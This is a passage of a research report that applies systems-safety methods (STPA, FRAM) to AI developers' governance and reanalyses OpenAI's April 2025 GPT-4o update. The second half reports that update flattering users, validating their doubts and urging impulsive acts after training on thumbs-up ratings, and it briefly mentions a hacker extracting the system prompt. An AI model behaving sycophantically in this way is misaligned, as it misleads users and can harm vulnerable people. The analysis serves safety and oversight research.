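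Frontier developers publish no such document, so the team wrote one for a generic developer. They combined companies' safety frameworks and risk reports with enacted laws, and organized the result into a table of 21 rows. Each row had an entry for a controller, its control action, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. When the sources didn't mention one of these, the team wrote "absent" instead of guessing. They found about 50 points where the published account was incomplete or inconsistent.

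Four control actions had no named controller at all:

- keeping up to date the policy on which sensitive company resources a model can use
- assessing the catastrophic risks of the company's internal use of its models, with a summary every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the risk assessments and incident reports, so outsiders might expect to learn who does this work. But Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may have people doing all four jobs without disclosing who they are.

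These gaps matter more when a company is under commercial pressure. Suppose a model is earning money and its behaviour begins to worry the safety staff. They can take their evidence to the person who can pause the model, provided everyone knows who that is. If nobody knows, each executive can reasonably assume that the decision belongs to someone else, and the model stays in use by default.

The sources are clearer about who can expand a model's use than about who can reduce it. An executive-level safety officer can authorize temporary internal deployment before a full audit, but the team found no named person with the matching power to reduce deployment. The imbalance may be a little smaller than this suggests, because the team's table lists restricting deployment among the same officer's options when deciding how far to scale a model. The clearest gap is that no one is named as able to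 withdraw permission once people are using the model. The sources also describe no feedback to this officer for either decision, although the officer is the highest controller in the structure. The team includes the board in its description of the company but not among the 15 controllers.

STECA is good at finding a missing controller because every row has a place for one. The rows don't record rewards, rivals or deadlines, so a row can look complete even if the controller would lose a bonus for using the power described in it.

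The team's rules for evidence are a further obstacle to including incentives and culture. The team built the control structure only from official documents and laws. Whistleblower accounts and investigative journalism are the sources most likely to describe pressure from executives or a habit of ignoring problems, but the team used them only later, to judge whether the requirements it had derived held in practice. Under these rules, the team could not add an investor or a bonus to the diagram on the basis of a whistleblower's account.

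### Pressures inside the loss scenarios

Carlucci and colleagues grouped the about 250 loss scenarios in their STPA into 35 general types. One is "incentive misalignment", in which a controller knows the safe action but would face organizational or personal consequences for taking it. Another is "normalisation of deviance", in which repeated harmless alarms make a controller slow to respond to a real one. Both belong to the part of step four that covers bad decisions made despite good information.

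The incentive type explains four unsafe control actions, including an engineer's failure to reduce an agent's excessive permissions. But it does not specify who discourages the safe choice. The engineer might fear a manager's anger, a missed bonus or the loss of a customer, and each needs a different remedy. The longer list of scenarios may have included some of that detail before the team combined them.

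A language model wrote the candidate scenarios, and another instance of the same model sorted them into types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that such help can skew which scenarios an analyst considers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool and identifies hazards such as a report being emailed before anyone has resolved its validation errors. If many companies used the same tool, their analyses could all omit the same pressure.

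Barrett and colleagues are more specific about pressure, though their analysis has a narrower boundary. They describe people who recognize that an AI system needs restricting but are unwilling to restrict it because the organization depends on it for revenue or competitive advantage. Powerful investors may resist limits on their returns, and leaders who have staked their reputations on a project may be slow to admit it has problems. In another scenario, a company drops a safety measure after a period without accidents, or to gain an advantage over rivals that keep theirs.

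All of these explain why the human controller has a poor control algorithm. An STPA with a narrow boundary can therefore still include pressure, but it doesn't treat the investors in the scenario as controllers, so the analyst doesn't examine their actions in step three or ask what feedback they would need. The resulting safety requirements can apply only to the person under pressure.

Barrett and colleagues also describe developers that fail to agree on shared safety standards. They attribute this largely to different values and different information, and cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, on the limits of fair methods for combining people's preferences. Disagreement is an obstacle, but the race model described earlier does not depend on it. An analyst who blamed only disagreement would recommend more discussion, but the companies also need an enforceable rule.

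In his published examples, Mylius likewise includes competitive pressure as the cause of one unsafe decision.

Of the five studies, only the one by Rismani and colleagues includes time pressure in step three as well as step four. It describes a group of unsafe control actions that come from poor coordination, such as when developers receive safety requirements too late to meet them before a deadline. In one of its loss scenarios, an analyst responsible for safety requirements doesn't have time to review a dataset before the product launches, so the product's safety filter is poor.

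Both examples come from the image generator case, for which the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. For the sepsis alert, she had a preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin pump, she met two researchers every month for eight months. The deadlines may have come up because she spoke to more people, or because companies release image generators to the public, while both medical products were still in development. Three cases aren't enough to separate these explanations, but another team could easily do similar interviews.

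### Safeguards that weaken together

Carlucci and colleagues' third method, FRAM, examines how ordinary variations in work combine. Their most relevant finding concerns the group that sets policies and permissions. Its rules affect four activities at once, from giving the AI agent a task to approving the code it writes. Over several months, the group grants exceptions and leaves its review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the wish for higher productivity, and all reduce the safety margin.

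Pressure that weakens every safeguard does much more harm than pressure that weakens only one. Suppose a company has four independent safeguards that each catch 90 percent of problems, so that one problem in 10,000 gets past all of them. If one safeguard falls to 80 percent, two in 10,000 get through. If the same deadline reduces all four to 80 percent, 16 in 10,000 get through. Someone checking only a weakened safeguard would see the same modest decline in both cases.

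STPA can include each of these declines as a separate loss scenario, but an analyst who works through one control action at a time may not notice that they share a cause. FRAM makes the shared cause easier to find because it shows how one activity's output affects the other four.

Even the FRAM model by Carlucci and colleagues omits the source of deadline pressure. FRAM has a place for time limits in every activity, but they left out sprint deadlines and the release schedule to keep the model simple. They discuss how deadline pressure makes people write hasty instructions or review code less carefully, but no activity in the model sets the deadline. An analyst using the model would therefore see how the deadline affects the engineer, but not that an executive chose it.

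The drift is also a prediction, because the team worked from public documents. These describe how companies intend to work, whereas FRAM is designed for observing what people actually do. The team says only operational data from inside a company could confirm whether its safeguards are drifting together.

### What participants added to a city's map

De Troya and colleagues let people outside the research team change the diagram in their study of Avola, software that applies written welfare rules to each applicant and gives the caseworker a recommendation. The researchers drew a first version, mostly from the city's public register of algorithms, which lists Avola, and printed it on large sheets of paper. Two municipal employees, two people from civil society groups and two from the ombudsman's office then wrote on the sheets whatever they thought was missing.

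| Group | What they added | What they questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal staff | The political bodies above the tool: aldermen, the city council, the interior ministry and both houses of parliament | Nothing that the paper reports |
| Civil society groups | More routes for complaints, including the data protection authority and the civil courts | Who took part in the risk assessments, and who holds the software company to account |
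| Ombudsman's staff | Support organizations and counsellors who help citizens | Whether citizens know which data the city uses |

Information from the municipal staff made the largest difference to the top of the control structure. They explained that the aldermen had commissioned both Avola and the register, and relied on risk assessments when deciding whether to approve a system. An analyst could now ask what happens when the aldermen approve a tool based on a poor assessment. The reporting relationships among the people responsible for one piece of software are harder to find than the names of a city council and a parliament.

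Outsiders were better at questioning what the city took for granted. The register emphasizes that a caseworker makes the final decision, but a civil society participant pointed out that it couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. The researchers built this into a loss scenario in which a caseworker short of time may hesitate to disagree with Avola, because disagreeing means writing a justification for colleagues to check. If people in the office also believe that software applying the law can't be wrong, an applicant could lose their benefits because of an error in their data.

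Agreeing with the software takes less work than disagreeing, so the city has created an incentive without offering anyone a bonus. An AI company could do the same by requiring a long report from anyone who delays a release but only a signature from anyone who approves it. Under Leveson and Thomas's test, the reporting rule would be a control action because managers set it. The belief that the software must be right would still be a cause in a loss scenario.

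The ombudsman's staff added the least and were doubtful about the exercise. One noted that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map, and another said the office was interested in how people are affected, not in systems. Their objection shows a limit to what adding participants can achieve, because someone may know a great deal about how an organization treats people and still find boxes and arrows a poor way to express it.

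De Troya and colleagues say the participants helped them find hazards that the register alone would not have revealed. That is a fairly low standard, because the researchers also had interviews and internal documents, and a second team of safety engineers might have found the same hazards with more time. Only six people annotated the maps, so the differences between groups may partly be differences between individuals. The study left out Avola's developers because its main subject was the register, so no participant could have described the contracts, budgets or deadlines the developers worked under.

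A frontier developer would need a different group. A contractor who tests models could describe how contractors report problems in practice, and an investor could provide the sales forecast behind a launch date. Former employees might be the most useful, because they know the company and no longer depend on its managers.

### Governance processes without incentives

Mylius suggests a more formal way to widen an analysis. Two tables in his paper cover 15 governance processes, such as risk assessments, emergency procedures and incident reports. One describes what each process can contribute to an STPA, and the other describes what an STPA can contribute to that process.

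The company's existing internal processes, roles and resources should appear in the control structure, and the unsafe control actions then suggest which of them to change. For example, the structure might include a safety team that can advise against a release but not stop it. If step three shows that executives could approve a dangerous model over the team's objection, the company could give the team the power to put a release on hold. The next version of the diagram would include that power as a control action.

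When outsiders scrutinize a company, Mylius classes their requests as control actions and the company's responses as feedback. Leveson and Thomas's test doesn't support classing every request this way, because a regulator that can punish a refusal has some control over the company, while a journalist who asks the same question doesn't. An analyst who treated the two alike would overestimate how much the company has to disclose.

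Neither table has an entry for pay, investors or competitors, although Mylius includes competitive pressure in his own loss scenarios. A company could therefore connect its STPA to every process on the list and still leave out the reasons its executives are in a hurry. Adding an entry would be easy. Bonus plans, investors' conditions and sales targets would go into the STPA as evidence of what each controller gains or loses by acting safely, and the company could use the STPA to identify which rewards it should change.

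### Three explanations for what is missing

An influence may be missing because STPA's definitions exclude it, because the analysts chose a narrower subject, or because they had no information about it. All three reasons appear in the five studies, but not equally often. A dash means that kind of reason doesn't appear in the main text.

| Study | The method's definitions | Choice of scope | Lack of information |
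|---|---|---|---|
| Carlucci and colleagues | — | They kept the models small enough to interpret | It limited depth and confidence, but less than they expected |
| Barrett and colleagues | — | They left management and regulation out | — |
| Rismani and colleagues | Control and feedback capture social influence poorly | Their boundaries did not focus on governance | Available information helped determine the boundaries |
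| de Troya and colleagues | System maps can't tell the human story | They left out the tool's developers | The register was too abstract, and an internal assessment lacked detail |
| Mylius | — | He analyzed one use of AI inside a company | — |

The definitions explain some of the gaps. Rismani and colleagues write that describing every interaction as control or feedback limits how well an analyst can capture joint decisions and social influence. No controller issues norms, so there is good reason to leave them out of step three. That doesn't justify leaving them out of the whole analysis, since several of the studies include habits and beliefs in loss scenarios.

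The same researchers also show that the same message can be feedback or a control action, depending on policy. They treat the sepsis alert as feedback if a doctor is free to ignore it, but as a control action if the hospital requires doctors to follow it. An analyst could treat a sales forecast in the same way, as feedback while executives can set it aside and as a control action once the board makes it a target.

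Boards and regulators both easily pass Leveson and Thomas's test for controllers, so definitions can't explain why they are missing from the analyses. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, STAMP explicitly brings regulation, organizational context and management into the engineering analysis. Leveson's own diagrams extend up to the legislature. Rismani and colleagues expect that their version of STPA could be used to examine governance, because analysts in other fields have already used STPA this way.

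Scope is therefore the best explanation for these gaps, and all five studies state or imply it. Carlucci and colleagues thought that combining harms to the company with harms to society would make the analysis too diffuse to produce useful requirements. Their choice is reasonable for a study of a coding agent, but later analysts may copy the three-controller diagram as a standard picture of a frontier developer and forget that the executives were left out to save space.

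Lack of information is harder to judge. Carlucci and colleagues worried that public documents wouldn't be enough, but found that this was "less of a problem than we expected". That finding applies to their subject, on which companies publish a good deal. A study of the boardroom might run out of material much sooner, because developers seldom publish bonus plans or minutes of meetings about launch dates. Funding may now be easier to study than norms, since Anthropic's securities filings disclose its computing commitments, while no comparable source covers what its staff are afraid to say.

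Access to internal documents wouldn't always help. De Troya and colleagues obtained the city's unpublished assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights. The form asked how the city measured errors, and the city answered that they were too marginal to quantify. The researchers attribute this to a lack of expertise or resources, so the city had no better answer to put in the public register. A frontier developer might similarly never have counted how often a deadline has shortened a test.

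Scope and information also affect each other. Rismani and colleagues based their boundaries partly on what information they could find, so missing information could narrow their scope. A reader who saw only the finished diagram couldn't tell whether the scope limit or the lack of information came first.

An analysis may omit competitors for several reasons, so the omission doesn't prove that STPA can't represent them. Barrett and colleagues and Mylius both include competition while using the same basic method as Carlucci and colleagues, who don't. Including a pressure also doesn't prove that a step in the procedure prompted it. Researchers who study AI companies already know that these companies compete, and may have added competition from general knowledge.

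A team could learn more by repeating one of these studies with a wider boundary and noting each difficulty. They might add a board, investors and a rival to the three-controller diagram. If most of the missing influences then fit easily, the original scope was the main obstacle. If the team knows that staff are afraid to delay a release but can't decide where to put that fear in the diagram, the definitions are the problem. If they can draw an arrow for the executives' bonuses but can't find out what the bonuses reward, they need better information and know which document to ask for.

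## One release decision analysed with and without the pressures

OpenAI's decision to release an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is unusually well documented for a frontier developer. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and the company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published two accounts of the mistake, and reporters later interviewed people who had worked on the model. These sources give enough detail to analyse the launch with STPA twice, first with only the formal review process and then with usage measures, rival companies and the low standing of testers' informal judgement added.

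### The update and its withdrawal

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy in an AI model as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the April update validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause was in the training, in which OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, it had said in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

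Before launch, the update went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, but no test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
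| A/B test, which gives different versions to different users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and a week later called that the wrong decision.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to this version, which staff called HH. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too much. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

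OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. This account could be consistent with the discussion on Slack if that discussion never became a formal test result.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and users started complaining almost at once. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring a version from March. That version was also sycophantic, according to a Wall Street Journal article published on To Vima. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

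### A plain run on the formal process

The losses are serious physical or psychological harm to users, and damage to their finances or relationships from acting on bad advice. The hazard is that ChatGPT's default model reinforces users' false beliefs or dangerous impulses. Four controllers are enough to analyse this decision.

| Controller | Acts on | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
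| Executives | Launch group | Launch policy, resources | Launch reports |
| Launch group | Default model in ChatGPT | Approving, withholding or withdrawing an update | Results of the four checks, users' complaints |
| Safety team | Launch group | Blocking a launch | Safety test results |
| Training team | Candidate versions | Choosing and weighting reward signals | Test scores, users' ratings |

The diagram is partly inference. "Launch group" stands for whoever made the decision, since OpenAI writes only that "we decided". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but no published source lists who approved it. The diagram doesn't show the expert testers as controllers because they could object to a launch but apparently couldn't stop one. It treats their objections as feedback to the launch group.

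Approval can be unsafe in all four of the ways STPA identifies. The launch group might withhold an update that would repair a dangerous fault in the current model, or approve one that reinforces delusions. It might approve an update before anyone has investigated the testers' objection, or leave it in use after complaints have revealed its fault. In April the group approved a harmful update, and did so too early.

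The next table explains those decisions using only feedback, process models and the formal rules for blocking a launch. "Documented" means OpenAI has confirmed the fact, "reported" means it comes from journalists or their sources, and "inferred" means it is the analyst's own reading.

| Loss scenario in the plain run | Evidence | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No test measures sycophancy, so good scores give false confidence | Documented | Test every update for sycophancy |
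| The A/B test measures whether users like the model, and the group takes this to mean that it is good for them | Documented | Measure signs of harm in the A/B test |
| The testers' warning is too vague to act on | Vagueness documented, effect inferred | Testers describe the behaviour and attach examples |
| Only the safety tests can block a launch, and they mostly cover malicious users | Documented | Faults in behaviour can block a launch |
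| The group expects a subtle change and underestimates its effect | Expectation documented, effect inferred | Small updates get a full behaviour review |
| Each training change looks good alone, so the group assumes that they are safe together | Combined effect documented, assumption inferred | Test combinations of changes for behaviour |
| The group restores an older version without checking it for the same fault | Fault reported, missing check inferred | Test the fallback version before launch |

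The A/B test deserved less weight than it got, because user ratings had helped both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to flatter people would get good ratings in training and in the test.

Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic and that users like sycophantic updates as often as sound ones. A good A/B result then leaves the chance of sycophancy at 10 percent. Suppose also that testers feel something is off with 60 percent of sycophantic updates and 15 percent of the others. Their vague objection then raises the chance to about 31 percent. On these assumptions, the launch group relied on a test that couldn't detect the hazard and set aside its only useful evidence about it.

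The analysis without the pressures does well by one standard, in that its table yields much the same list of changes that OpenAI promised. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let faults in behaviour block a launch, give hands-on testing more weight and improve its A/B tests. But the agreement is partly circular, because most of the facts in the table come from OpenAI's own explanation of what went wrong.

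### How well the record supports each pressure

The evidence is strongest for usage measures. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking how often people used ChatGPT was controversial when OpenAI began doing it in early 2023, and that researchers asked why usage would matter. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

Dashboards at OpenAI showed employees how much GPT-4o was adding to the number of daily users, and the company promoted those figures at staff meetings and on Slack, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation that Low (2025) reposted.

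An analyst can therefore model the usage measure as a control action by the executives, with praise as the reward. The claim that praise affected this launch is an inference. No published source shows that anyone's pay depended on HH or that the update had a numerical target.

The evidence on rivals is more general. The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* describes an internal strategy paper for the first half of 2025. In it, OpenAI lists Claude, Gemini and Copilot among ChatGPT's near-term competitors and praises a culture of "speed, bold moves, and self-disruption". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT future just revealed* dates the paper to late 2024. OpenAI also paid close attention to LM Arena, a public website that ranks models by which of two answers visitors prefer.

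None of this connects a particular rival's launch to the April decision. In August 2025 a lawyer for the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before his death, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version to market to win the AI race. That is an allegation, and the lawyer didn't identify the April update. The pressure run includes rivals' launches as information that reaches the executives and the launch group, and their effect on HH is inferred.

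The norm about testers, that numbers outrank judgement, would explain two decisions on record. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that performance metrics took priority over "vibes" when the company decided on HH. Schechner and colleagues report that some employees had earlier warned that relying too heavily on users' preferences could make a model unsafe, but engineers kept using those preferences because GPT-4o had been so popular. Two cases don't establish a norm, however, and the formal rules already gave the testers little power. The analysis therefore treats the norm as a possible cause of what the launch group decided and of what the testers chose to report.

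### Scenarios that only the pressure run finds

When analysts enter the usage measure as a control action, step three applies to it. Executives might praise growth when people are returning for flattery, or give no comparable praise to a tester who finds a fault. They might celebrate an A/B result before the behaviour review is over. They might also keep using the measure after learning that heavy use can accompany harm.

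OpenAI had some reason to worry about the last of these. In the autumn of 2024, its safety researchers and a team at MIT analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more, but it makes daily return a doubtful measure of whether a model is good for people.

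With the three pressures entered, step four produces six scenarios that the plain run did not.

| Loss scenario added by the pressure run | Evidence | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The launch group understands the testers' objection but approves the update because it raises usage | Measure reported, motive inferred | Someone whose success does not depend on usage decides when testers and test scores disagree |
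| Testers expect to lose to the numbers, so they discuss sycophancy among themselves and report only that the model feels off | Slack channel reported, reason inferred | Testers write directly to that person, and the company tracks how often an objection changes a launch |
| The group doesn't investigate the objection because a delay might help a rival | Inferred | An objection starts a minimum period of investigation that news about rivals cannot shorten |
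| The training team relies more on users' ratings because models trained on them were popular | Reported | The training team needs the safety team's agreement to give ratings more weight |
| The company restores a version it suspects because an older one is less capable | Choice reported, link to rivals inferred | The safety team chooses the fallback version before launch |
| A safer model proves less popular, and a new usage goal leads staff to bring the fault back | New goal reported, return of the fault inferred | Each usage goal comes with a limit on harm, and setting one reopens the analysis |

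The first row changes the diagnosis most. In the plain run, the launch group makes a bad decision because its information is poor, so most of the requirements improve that information. In the pressure run, the group could have understood the problem and launched anyway. A sycophancy test wouldn't solve this problem, because somebody has to decide what score counts as a failure, and a group that wants to launch has a reason to choose a lenient threshold. The incentive model described earlier predicts the same thing when the company measures growth precisely but barely measures careful judgement.

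The runs also differ on the return to the March version. In the plain run, the return is an oversight that a test would prevent. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, so the company had at least some idea that the older version was too sycophantic as well. It had another reason to keep that version, and a test alone wouldn't have removed that reason.

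Later events partly fit the last row. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less, and many users complained that it was cold. In October Turley told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December, with Google gaining ground, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", meaning the same broad kind of data that had contributed to the April failure.

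OpenAI's two accounts from the spring describe no change in how the company measured or praised its teams, so the pressure's return isn't surprising. The fault may not have returned with it. OpenAI had adjusted its training to limit the influence of users' ratings, and psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the charity Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Repairs like those in the plain run may therefore have held, at least for a while, under more competition than before.

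No direct evidence supports the row about a delay that helps a rival. An STPA can still include it, because an STPA lists what could happen. But it would be a poor basis for explaining why OpenAI launched HH, and an investigator using CAST should leave it out of the findings until a document or witness supports it.

### What hindsight contributed

Both runs are open to hindsight bias, because the analyst knows that the update failed and why. The missing sycophancy test is the obvious example, but an analyst could have noticed the gap before the release by comparing the list of launch tests with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guide to how its models should behave. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. A researcher had also described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

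The scenario in which a safer model leads to a new usage goal seems obvious after October 2025, but it is much less certain that anybody would have thought of it in April.

The comparison is also weak because the run with the pressures was a second look at the same decision, and a second look usually turns up something new, whatever the analyst adds to the diagram. Separating the effect of the pressures from the effect of looking again would take independent teams, as in the trial suggested earlier for the guidewords. The count of seven scenarios against six doesn't mean much either, since analysts divide scenarios differently.

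An analyst also can't tell from a single failure how much the pressures raised the risk. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, presumably with the same dashboards and many of the same rivals. The analyst would need to know how the launch group treated testers' objections to the other updates, including any objections that turned out to be wrong.

### Causes that only insiders knew

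In April 2025 an outsider could have guessed that OpenAI cared about usage and watched its competitors. Guidewords such as "pressures" would have prompted the guess, and it would have led to several of the added requirements. But the guess would not have revealed the particular causes, and neither run could have found these without help from inside:

- the weight that the training team gave to users' ratings
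- the employees' earlier warnings about those ratings
- the Slack channel about sycophancy
- the emails that Altman and other leaders received in March from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, which he forwarded to colleagues as something to look into
- the fact that OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of distress

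The update's hidden system prompt may also belong on the list. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it, and Fortune (2025) reported that it included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, that instruction probably made the flattery worse, but OpenAI doesn't name it as a cause in either of its accounts.

Access wouldn't have made the two runs equal. An employee doing the plain run would have asked what feedback the launch group received, and so might have found the Slack channel and the emails, but would have had no particular reason to ask which charts people applauded at staff meetings.

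More of the record may become public. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company in October. The most useful document would show what the people who approved HH had read beforehand. If they had never seen the testers' discussion of sycophancy, missing feedback explains much of the decision, and the plain run was nearly sufficient. If they had read it and launched anyway, better feedback would not have been enough, and the usage measure and the testers' low standing become much more likely explanations.
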